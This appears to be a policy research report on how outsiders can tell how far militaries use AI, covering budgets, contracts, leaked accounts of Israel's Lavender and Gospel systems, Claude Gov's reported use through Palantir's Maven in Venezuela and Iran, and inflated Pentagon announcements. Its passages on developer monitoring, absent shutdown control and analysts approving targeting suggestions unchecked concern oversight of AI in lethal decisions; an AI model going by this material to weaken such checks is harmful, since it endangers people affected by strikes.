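Budget requests are the most regular source of public information. The Defense Department asked for $874 million to develop AI in the 2022 fiscal year, up from $841 million the year before. GAO warns that these sums do not cover all the department's AI spending. The requests are also for future development, so they are better evidence of intentions than of deployment.

The US Defense Department announces most contracts worth $7.5 million or more on the day it awards them, and its entries in the federal procurement database become public after 90 days. If the Army openly bought software to rank targets, an outsider might learn the supplier, the price and a vague description. The outsider would still not know whether any unit had started using the software, and suppliers have their own reasons for not disclosing this.

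Accidents sometimes reveal how people and machines shared a decision. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry described how the system had classified the aircraft and how little time the Patriot crew had to question the result. But Britain had lost two people and wanted an explanation. A less serious error, such as Army software sending a drone to photograph an empty field, would probably lead to no inquiry or report.

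The role of software in a disaster may stay hidden even when the disaster is public. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. Nobody could hide a strike like that for long, but any part software had in choosing the target is much easier to conceal, and readers can't tell from reports of the strike alone whether it had one.

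Documents can also become public through Freedom of Information Act requests, as some earlier editions of the targeting doctrine did. The act exempts classified material, so it works best for unpublished but unclassified documents, like the 2026 revision.

Leaks can reveal military uses of AI that other channels miss. US forces used the AI company Anthropic's model Claude, through a contract with the software firm Palantir, when they attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings. No budget line or inventory would have shown whether Claude was used in the operation, but the reports depend on what the newspaper's sources knew and chose to disclose.

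### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about two of Israel's targeting systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. In November 2023 he used interviews with current and former members of Israeli intelligence to describe the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures in Gaza as targets. In April 2024 he described Lavender, which marks individual people as suspected militants, after six intelligence officers who had served in the war spoke to him anonymously.

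According to these officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army had checked a sample by hand and found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, then allowed officers to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. If that was typical, the army had nearly delegated the decision to Lavender while officially keeping a human check.

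The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. It had been much more open about the Gospel, which it had advertised on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. The officers and the army therefore agree that both systems exist, but they dispute how far officers deferred to Lavender. On that question, the public has only the officers' accounts and the army's denial.

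Several filters shaped those accounts. People who object to what they saw have more reason to talk than people who thought the system worked well. Each officer knew their own unit and shift, so 20 seconds per target may describe one team in one period of the war. Because Israel has conscription and large reserves, many former intelligence officers are civilians whom a reporter can meet. Israeli media must also submit some security stories to a military censor before publication. Six people with first-hand knowledge are still much better evidence than a press release, especially that the practice existed, but they are weaker evidence of how common it was.

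Classification also affects which systems the public hears about. Suppose an army has 100 AI systems, of which 10 help to choose human targets and 90 handle supplies and paperwork. If each targeting system has a 30% chance of leaking and each of the others has a 1% chance, the public would hear of about three targeting systems and one other system on average. Roughly three-quarters of the known systems would then be targeting systems, compared with 10% of all the army's systems. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible because few officers would risk prison to expose a supply system.

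### States that reveal less

Military AI is relatively easy to observe in the United States and Israel. China has no independent auditor like GAO and no free press to receive leaks, and in 2022 Russia made it a crime to "discredit" its armed forces. The fragments that do reach the public come through other routes, such as Ukraine's publication of components from captured Russian drones, including processors that can run AI on board. This physical evidence is hard to fake on a large scale, but it covers only captured weapons, and Ukraine decides what to publish.

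*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 Chinese military contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020 and estimated that the military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Public contracts are valuable evidence of what the military was buying, but they leave out the most secret purchases and, like American contracts, reveal little about whether soldiers use the products.

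As a result, much of the public record of military AI is about American systems. Suppose that the United States and China had each deployed 100 systems, and that 20 of the American systems but only 2 of the Chinese ones had left a public trace. An outsider might conclude that the United States was far ahead. In an arms race, each side also responds to the other. When the record covers mainly one side, it is hard to tell whether American commanders are reacting to systems that China has deployed or to systems they only fear it has.

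## What AI vendors and contractors do not disclose

Private companies build much of the AI that the US military uses, and they may keep even unclassified information secret for commercial reasons. A company may hide its prices so that rivals can't undercut it, or its software designs so that rivals can't copy them. These secrets can be harder to access than classified files, which people with the right clearance can read, because a company can withhold them from its business partners and sometimes from the military itself.

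### From developer to military user

A large language model such as Claude usually passes through several organisations before a soldier uses it. A developer trains the model, a cloud provider runs it on computers cleared for secret data, and an integrator builds it into a larger product for the military. In the best-documented American case, these companies are Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir. Palantir's product, Maven Smart System, is a map-based program that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and helps staff choose targets and match them with weapons. One of its users is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

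*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that a Palantir software layer called AIP links language models to Maven, so that an analyst can type a question about the battlefield and get an answer in ordinary language. Claude has been the model behind this feature. Some of the detail comes from unpublished Palantir documents, so readers cannot check it.

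The table lists what an outsider might want to know about Claude's military use. The middle column is partly inferred from how such systems usually work.

| Fact | Who probably has it | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Developer, integrator, Pentagon | Parts that came out in a 2026 lawsuit |
| Model version | All of them | The product name, Claude Gov |
| Volume of use | Cloud provider, integrator, Pentagon | Rough user totals for Maven, not for Claude |
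| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Integrator, Pentagon | General descriptions of Palantir's tools |
| Refusals | Integrator, Pentagon | Claude Gov refuses less than the civilian version |
| Failures | Pentagon, perhaps the integrator | Anthropic reports only positive feedback |

Even the user totals are uncertain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Neither figure shows how many users ever asked Claude a question.

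The Pentagon may not know much about the software either. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for working with technology companies, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets explaining, for example, how they would keep others from manipulating their models. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the unit reviewed the results a year later and found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check, and depended on suppliers to monitor themselves.

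### What a developer can see

In March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so the case depended partly on what a developer can see and do once its model is on a military network.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies models to the Pentagon. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that resemble real work, without Anthropic's supervision. Once they approve it, the model stays fixed. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. An update requires training a new model, which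 goes through the same tests.

On the civilian version of Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the military is therefore only a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

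Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to play down its control. In April it also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the government, which had a better view of its own networks and strong reason to contradict Anthropic, dropped the claim about backdoor access. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling.

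The ruling also bears on what *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) calls version drift, the concern that a supplier's update to a model will change how it behaves in military use. That can't happen unnoticed if the model is static and the Pentagon tests each replacement. But outsiders don't know which version ran on a given day, and they can't assume that published tests of the civilian Claude apply to Claude Gov, which Anthropic built to refuse fewer requests.

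Anthropic seems to have learned about Claude's military use partly from others. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used advanced model, and cites the *New York Times*. After the Venezuela raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the US forces had used Claude, according to *Scientific American*. An Anthropic spokesman said at the time that the company works closely with its partners to make sure they follow its policies. Since Anthropic can't see the prompts, it has to rely largely on what those partners tell it.

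A developer's "no comment" is very weak evidence about whether its model was used in an operation. Anthropic would give the same answer whether or not Claude had been used, and it might not know.

### Gaps in the developers' usage studies

AI developers publish studies of how people use their models, based on large samples of conversations that software sorts by topic. For the 2025 reports in its Economic Index series, Anthropic sampled conversations from its app and later added traffic from customers who connect directly to its programming interface. OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* covers consumer accounts but not business ones.

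Neither sample includes classified work. Anthropic can't include Claude Gov in its studies because it can't read the prompts. OpenAI's consumer sample excludes the custom version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon offers on its own platform for drafting reports and analysing documents. A soldier who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account for help with a report may be in the sample, but would be counted like any other consumer.

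Classified use has no chance of appearing in these studies. A finding that most people use Claude for coding or writing therefore applies only to civilian users, and readers can't infer from it whether or how Central Command uses Claude.

### Contracts that reveal little

Public spending records could make Anthropic's military work look less advanced than it is. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic describes its agreement as one to work out possible uses and eventually design a prototype. But the military had been using Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March. An outsider who searched the records for Anthropic's name might find the prototype agreement and conclude that the military was still planning how to use Claude.

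When an integrator supplies the model, the government's payment normally appears under the integrator's name. Federal procurement rules require contractors to report many of their direct subcontracts, but not classified information or long-term supply agreements that serve several contracts. A licence for a language model could fall under either exception.

The July 2025 agreements were also "other transactions", which are exempt from much of procurement law. Congress introduced these agreements in 1989 to attract universities and other organisations that seldom worked for the military. Toh and Ayoub cite GAO figures that put spending through them, on all technologies, at $1.8 billion in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since made them one of two default ways to buy software.

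Companies with such agreements do not have to certify their costs and prices, so government negotiators and auditors lack certified figures, which the public would not have seen anyway. The Pentagon has waived the same requirement for Maven licences by classing them as commercial products. Toh and Ayoub doubt that civilian prices are much of a guide, because few civilian customers need software that handles classified information. Certified figures might have shown how much of Maven's price was for Claude.

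The growth of other transactions makes military AI harder to follow, but it isn't a sign that suppliers have something to hide, because they have other reasons to like these agreements. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They preferred contracts that the Pentagon awards quickly and that let both sides revise the work as they go, which suits the way companies develop AI.

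Large framework agreements also make it harder to tell which AI systems the military is buying. In 2025 the Army merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It covers Maven licences and Titan, a command system that combines battlefield data. The Army now places orders under this agreement, and an order described as "software licences" could be for either product, with or without a language model. The Pentagon has also awarded $1 billion for cloud computing under a 2022 agreement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but an order for computing capacity does not show which models will run on it.

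The records show much more clearly which companies are growing. Toh and Ayoub calculated from them that Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts in the 2025 fiscal year and that Anduril, which makes drones and the software to run them, earned $912 million. Outsiders often depend on anonymous accounts in newspapers to learn what officers did with the software.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

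On 13 February 2026, about six weeks after the 3 January raid that captured Maduro, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Claude had been used in the operation (carried by To Vima, 2026). The *Journal* cited "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many there were or who employed them. It did not say what Claude had done, and noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, the Pentagon declined to comment, and Palantir did not immediately respond. Reuters covered the story in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

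Other outlets made the claim more specific. Four days later, Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarised the article and added that the mission had reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting", a detail not in the text To Vima carried. According to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the *Wall Street Journal* had said it was unclear exactly how US forces used Claude. Toh and Ayoub call the use "reported" in one passage and present it as fact in another.

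The *Journal* also pointed out that Anthropic's general guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, which made the raid look like a violation. But the district court later found that the Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a looser policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Whether the raid broke that policy depends on what Claude did.

The nearest thing to official confirmation is a memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, which the government had to produce in court. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active military operations, although the main contractor's agreement allowed that use. He later said that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a software supplier. The court's account names neither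 the operation nor the supplier, but it closely matches the reports about Venezuela and Palantir. Michael wrote the memo to justify punishing Anthropic, so he may have exaggerated how hostile the question was. He had less reason to invent the military use, because it was awkward for his argument that Claude was a security risk.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, a day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The *Journal* soon reported that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The *Journal* again cited people familiar with the matter, according to GigaLaw's *Hours After Trump's Ban, U.S. Uses Anthropic Tools for Iran Attack*.

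Three people familiar with Maven told the *Washington Post* that the system was helping to select and prioritise targets in Iran, and the *Post* reported that Claude was embedded in it, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*. Two of the three said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two also said that most parts of the military used Maven with Claude daily. The link blog skybrian quotes both passages.

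This wording makes it hard to tell which part of the system suggested the targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* credits Maven as a whole. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mainly gives people an easier way to work with the rest of Maven, which could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. That argument relies partly on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* and not on an inspection of the software. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who thought language models could do more, such as finding patterns in thousands of objects that image-recognition software had detected. He was describing what the models can do, not what Claude did in Iran. Claude may have compiled a target list there or summarised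 one that older software had produced.

Officials confirmed more about Maven than about Claude. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). But as of 5 March the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude (George Washington University, 2026, *Media Tip Sheet*), and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic answered questions from The National (2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic", and Michael said the Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier. Both were describing the general arrangement, not a particular operation.

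Set against the five levels of adoption, the evidence looks like this:

| Level | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Michael says the contract allowed the use | The phase-out period allowed continued use |
| Access | Reported, through Palantir | Well supported, through Maven |
| Use | Reported, and probably supported by Michael's memo | Reported by two newspapers from anonymous sources |
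| Integration into a workflow | Unknown | Likely, if the accounts of daily use are right |
| Delegation | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the many outlets that covered the story repeated the *Journal* or the *Post*, and the two newspapers may have shared sources. The reports are still good evidence that US forces used Claude, since Michael's memo and Karp's remark support the same conclusion, but they are poor evidence about delegation. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, but the reports don't say how carefully anyone checked Maven's suggestions.

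A preliminary investigation into the strike on the school in Minab found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Defense One. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than the people responsible could verify it. That is plausible, but officers have also bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records when no AI was involved. To tell whether the staff had in effect delegated the decision, an investigator would need the missing details of who reviewed the target, for how long, and what the software showed them.

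### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some of this secrecy protects people. An enemy who knew the model version and its system prompts could test forged documents on a similar model until one passed as genuine. Records of who approved a strike could expose officers to revenge. Companies also have a fair claim to secrecy. Palantir, for example, spent money connecting language models to military data and might not sell to a customer that published the results.

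These arguments are weaker for general facts about use. The Pentagon has published demonstrations of Maven in which a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. Its chief AI officer has boasted publicly that one system now does work that used to take eight or nine systems. If officials can describe how Maven speeds up a strike, they could probably disclose whether staff must record their reasons for accepting a suggestion. The Pentagon could also publish the usage terms it agrees with suppliers, since the main terms for Claude have already become public in court.

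The Pentagon could also release yearly totals of users, refusals and known errors. Wei and Shu propose that the military keep its own log of model versions, prompts, human interventions and outcomes, and totals from such a log would not expose the individual entries. Monthly figures might reveal preparations for an attack, so they would have to be published late or only once a year. To protect trade secrets, Wei and Shu describe their own design only in outline and report no experiments, so readers cannot judge whether it would work.

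The most useful number for assessing loss-of-control risk would be how often people reject the software's suggestions. If analysts rejected 1 in 5 suggestions last year and 1 in 500 this year, either the software improved a great deal or the analysts stopped checking. An inspector could find out which by having other analysts review a sample of the accepted suggestions and count the errors.

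## Why announcements overstate military AI

The Pentagon has repeatedly announced how many of its staff use its chatbots, but it does not publish how often officers reject its targeting software's suggestions. Officials and vendors decide which numbers to release and tend to pick impressive ones. In this report, announcement inflation means the gap between what they say is deployed and what people actually use. It raises f, the chance of a public record without a real deployment.

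### Who gains from a wrong impression

Officials who want money have a reason to present AI as already successful. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo about Claude, described to a conservative think tank how fast AI had spread among Pentagon staff and defended the president's request for a $1.5 trillion defence budget (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). He also wanted more computing capacity, for which the Pentagon is requesting close to $30 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

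Vendors also gain from overstatement. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the spread of the Pentagon's chatbot site unprecedented and urges other agencies to copy it. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, discloses that he is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplied the site's first chatbot.

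Exaggeration can also start well below senior officials. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) recalls serving as an Army aviation officer when the Army wanted Apache helicopters to work with Shadow drones. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed because they had better ways to watch the ground. But the Army tended to promote people who reported success, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing it would end the programme. The Shadow was an older kind of drone, but officers who report on new AI tools face similar pressures, and a senior official may repeat their claims in good faith.

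Governments may exaggerate a weapon to deter an enemy, or exaggerate an enemy's weapons to justify their own. Michael told the Hudson audience that Chinese leaders "might use AI to substitute for human judgment" because they distrust their generals, but he named no Chinese system that does this.

When a use of AI is controversial, the same people have reason to understate it. Asked about risk in targeting, Michael said that people develop target lists "independently of AI", and that AI then helps to choose when to strike. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The official said that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These accounts give opposite impressions of AI's role, though they could both be true if Michael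 meant lists that planners draw up before a war.

The figure of 5,000 probably describes how many possible targets the system could handle rather than how many strikes it supported. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

Official claims can overstate or understate military AI use, so discounting them all by the same amount won't correct the error. An analyst who halved every claim would probably estimate the use of office chatbots more accurately and the use of AI in targeting less accurately.

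### What the GenAI.mil figures count

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's internal site for commercial chatbots. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the site and opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, as announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (CDAO, 2025). The site had 1.3 million users by May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are meant to have access, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

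Most of the official wording describes a cumulative count of everyone who has ever used the site, which cannot fall even if most people try it once and never return. About two months after the launch, the Pentagon had counted 1.1 million "unique users", according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In April an official put the total at 1.2 million "discrete users" (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 19 May Michael testified that 1.4 million people "have used" the Pentagon's tools (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). CDAO (2026) used the same verb in late June, when the total had passed 1.6 million.

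Other descriptions suggest regular use. Less than four weeks after his testimony, Michael told the Hudson audience that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil, and Marcuse later wrote of 1.7 million "active users". Michael may have been using a broader count, since ExecutiveGov listed 1.5 million AI users across the department and 1.3 million on GenAI.mil. That would explain the higher number, but not why he described the use as daily.

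The number of prompts gives a rough check. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) relays a Pentagon LinkedIn post that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by about 22 May, or about 44 prompts per user since the launch. Over roughly 115 working days, that averages about 500,000 prompts a day. At most about 500,000 people could therefore have sent a prompt on an average working day, or about 100,000 if each sent five. Use may have grown by June, but it would have had to triple for 1.5 million people to send even one prompt a day.

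Use per person may even have dropped. CDAO's history of its own work lists nearly 40 million prompts alongside the milestone of "1 million unique active users". The site passed a million users by early February. If the prompt count dates from then, users added only about 17 million prompts in the next three and a half months, which would fit many people trying a new tool and losing interest. But the history gives only the year, so the 40 million may be a later figure.

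The log-in total also includes people who logged in to satisfy a supervisor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers on launch day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected "every member of the department to log in", in a message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio.

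Percentages depend on whom the speaker counts as staff. The latest total of 1.7 million is 57% of the 3 million staff given in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article. Marcuse calls it more than 42% of the "total defense population", which implies about 4 million people. Michael put the number of staff at 3 million in the Senate and 3.5 million at Hudson.

The number of AI agents is even harder to interpret. On GenAI.mil, an agent is typically a chatbot that a user has set up for a particular task, often without any programming. Officials spoke of 100,000 agents in April, CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in June, and Marcuse said 100,000 in August. By May, users had run about 870,000 agent sessions, less than one per user.

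All of this work is unclassified. Vincent explains that Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are cleared on the site for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Typical jobs include filling in travel forms, writing job descriptions, and routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Michael said that at this level he was talking about "the average employee", not Central Command's warfighters. His best example was an annual report to Congress that staff could draft in 5 hours instead of 200. But *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that it's unclear whether the results are any good.

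GenAI.mil is a real deployment, and probably a large one. It is evidence that many office workers have tried chatbots, which could happen under either pathway, but it is almost no evidence about AI in combat. The Pentagon has separate agreements with AI companies to put their models on classified networks, but it has not published comparable user counts for those networks.

### Contract ceilings and money committed

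A contract's ceiling is the most the government could pay under it, and may be far more than the government has obligated, or legally committed to spend. The Pentagon's four July 2025 agreements with AI developers each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon initially obligated only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling, according to the award notice. It may have obligated more later, but the ceiling doesn't show how much OpenAI had been paid.

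The same confusion affects a widely quoted statistic, that the value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in a year. It comes from a 2024 Brookings report by Larson, Denford and colleagues, *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Spending by the U.S. Government*, and refers to potential value, meaning what the department would pay if it extended every contract to its full terms. They also reported the money obligated:

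| Defense Department AI contracts | Period to August 2022 | Period to August 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential value | $269 million | $4.3 billion | 16-fold |
| Money obligated | $190 million | $557 million | about 3-fold |

The department's obligations, the money it committed, roughly tripled. Their share of potential value fell from 71% to 13% because the department had signed contracts that left room for much more spending. The rise in obligations is still large, but someone who read the potential values in the first row as spending would overstate the growth about fivefold.

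Larson and colleagues searched for contracts whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. Part of the increase could come from old kinds of software being relabeled as AI became fashionable. The search would also have missed AI bought as part of something else, such as a radar, when the description didn't mention it. These errors have opposite effects on the totals, which don't show which error is larger.

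Obligated money is better evidence of deployment than a contract ceiling, but it can pay for a prototype that no unit ever uses. A ceiling becomes more informative when spending approaches it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion, citing growing demand. That suggests people were using the software, or at least that commands were ordering licences for it.

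### Replicator's promised thousands

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to counter China's advantage in numbers with cheap autonomous systems. The Pentagon promised to deliver "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler, and most were Switchblades, small drones that crash into their targets and explode. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

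Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall. The programme had no budget line of its own and used money from the armed services, which then insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical expertise to do so. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Steckler also blames the weak American industrial base.

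An announced target can mislead without being false if an analyst or a rival government treats the planned drones as if they existed. Announcements can therefore drive an arms race, as actual weapons do. If Chinese planners believed the Replicator announcement in 2023, for example, they may have started preparing for thousands of American drones that did not arrive on time.

The delivery count is also flawed. The Pentagon kept some of Replicator's systems classified, so outsiders may not know the full total. Delivered drones may sit in storage. Steckler notes that Replicator brought no new doctrine and that units received the drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

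A much less publicised programme did better. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. An analyst who judged the two programmes' progress by how prominently they were announced would have ranked them in the wrong order.

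### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Claims about autonomy are especially easy to inflate because an observer usually can't see whether a person or a program chose the target. The best-known case comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the Tripoli government drove back the army of commander Khalifa Haftar.

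The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys. It attributed these attacks to remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small explosive drone made by the Turkish company STM. It said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

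Many news outlets then reported that a drone had, for the first time, attacked or even killed people without human orders. The panel had not established this. Its sentence covered several kinds of weapon, and the panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had picked its own target, or anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. The panel was mainly concerned that someone had brought the weapons into Libya despite the embargo.

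Operating without a data link doesn't show that a weapon chose its own target either. Steckler describes drones in Ukraine that lose contact with their pilot but keep flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. The word "find" suggests that the panel meant a weapon that searches for targets itself, but describing that capability doesn't show that the weapon used it in battle.

STM's statements changed with its audience. It had marketed the Kargu-2 partly on its autonomous features, which might attract a military buyer. After the outcry in 2021, its chief executive told *Nikkei Asia* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial reason for each statement, so neither is strong evidence of how soldiers used the drone in Libya. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was there, but fairly weak evidence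 that anyone let it decide to kill.

### Where the Carnegie study finds real use

Steckler's study is a useful check on all these claims because he examines what happens after the announcement. He focused on autonomous drones, drawing on his Army service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He sorted the obstacles to adoption into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

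His main finding is that the US military increasingly uses AI but has not changed how it fights. Most of its AI systems are narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He expects the obstacles to slow wider adoption in peacetime or a limited war, and thinks even a total war would remove only some of them. For example, money and political support could arrive quickly, but American factories would still lack batteries and other parts that now come mostly from China.

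One of his interviews shows how a military unit can have access to AI without using it. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, according to a defence official, a warship captain postponed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. An announcement that the Navy had supplied the update would have been true even though the ship's crew was not using it.

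Steckler does find substantial use of AI for targeting in Iran and for steering many small drones in Ukraine. He credits Maven with making strikes in Iran faster and more numerous, and cites a 2025 CSIS report that AI guidance raises the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. But every drone still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. The head of a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". His remark deserves some weight because companies like his usually benefit when people think the technology is more advanced.

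Steckler did not count systems or survey a representative sample of units, so his study cannot show how common any obstacle is. Anyone who sets out to catalogue obstacles will find many, and his publishable interviews may have missed classified systems. He also says that drones are among the hardest cases. Software spreads more easily. For example, according to Marcuse, GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the order to launch it.

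Steckler also judges success by whether AI has transformed the military, which is not the standard that matters for loss of control. He mostly concludes that it hasn't yet. But a military could remain slow and bureaucratic almost everywhere while its targeting staff approved the software's suggestions without checking them. His findings give good reason to doubt claims of an "AI-first" force, but they are much weaker evidence that officers have delegated nothing.

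### Taking an announcement through the five levels

An analyst can test an announcement by looking for separate evidence at each of the five levels of adoption, rather than assuming that a number from one level holds at the next. Knowing that three million people have access to a system doesn't establish how many use it, and a million people could use it without delegating anything to it. At each level, the analyst should also ask whether the speaker would prefer a higher or a lower answer.

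Applied to GenAI.mil, the procedure gives these results:

| Level | Evidence to look for | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which systems may staff use, and with what data? | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, for sensitive but unclassified data |
| Access | How many people can open it? | More than 3 million |
| Use | How many people use it for real work, and how often? | About 1.7 million have used it at least once; up to May, probably far fewer than 500,000 on an average working day |
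| Integration into a workflow | Which standing procedures depend on it? | Policy search is moving to it; other cases are mostly anecdotes |
| Delegation | Which outputs take effect before anyone checks them? | No public evidence |

In June CDAO announced that it was shutting down GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its functions to GenAI.mil. This is better evidence of integration than another 100,000 log-ins would be, because staff who relied on GAMECHANGER will have to use the new site or find the documents another way. However, CDAO did not say how many people used GAMECHANGER.

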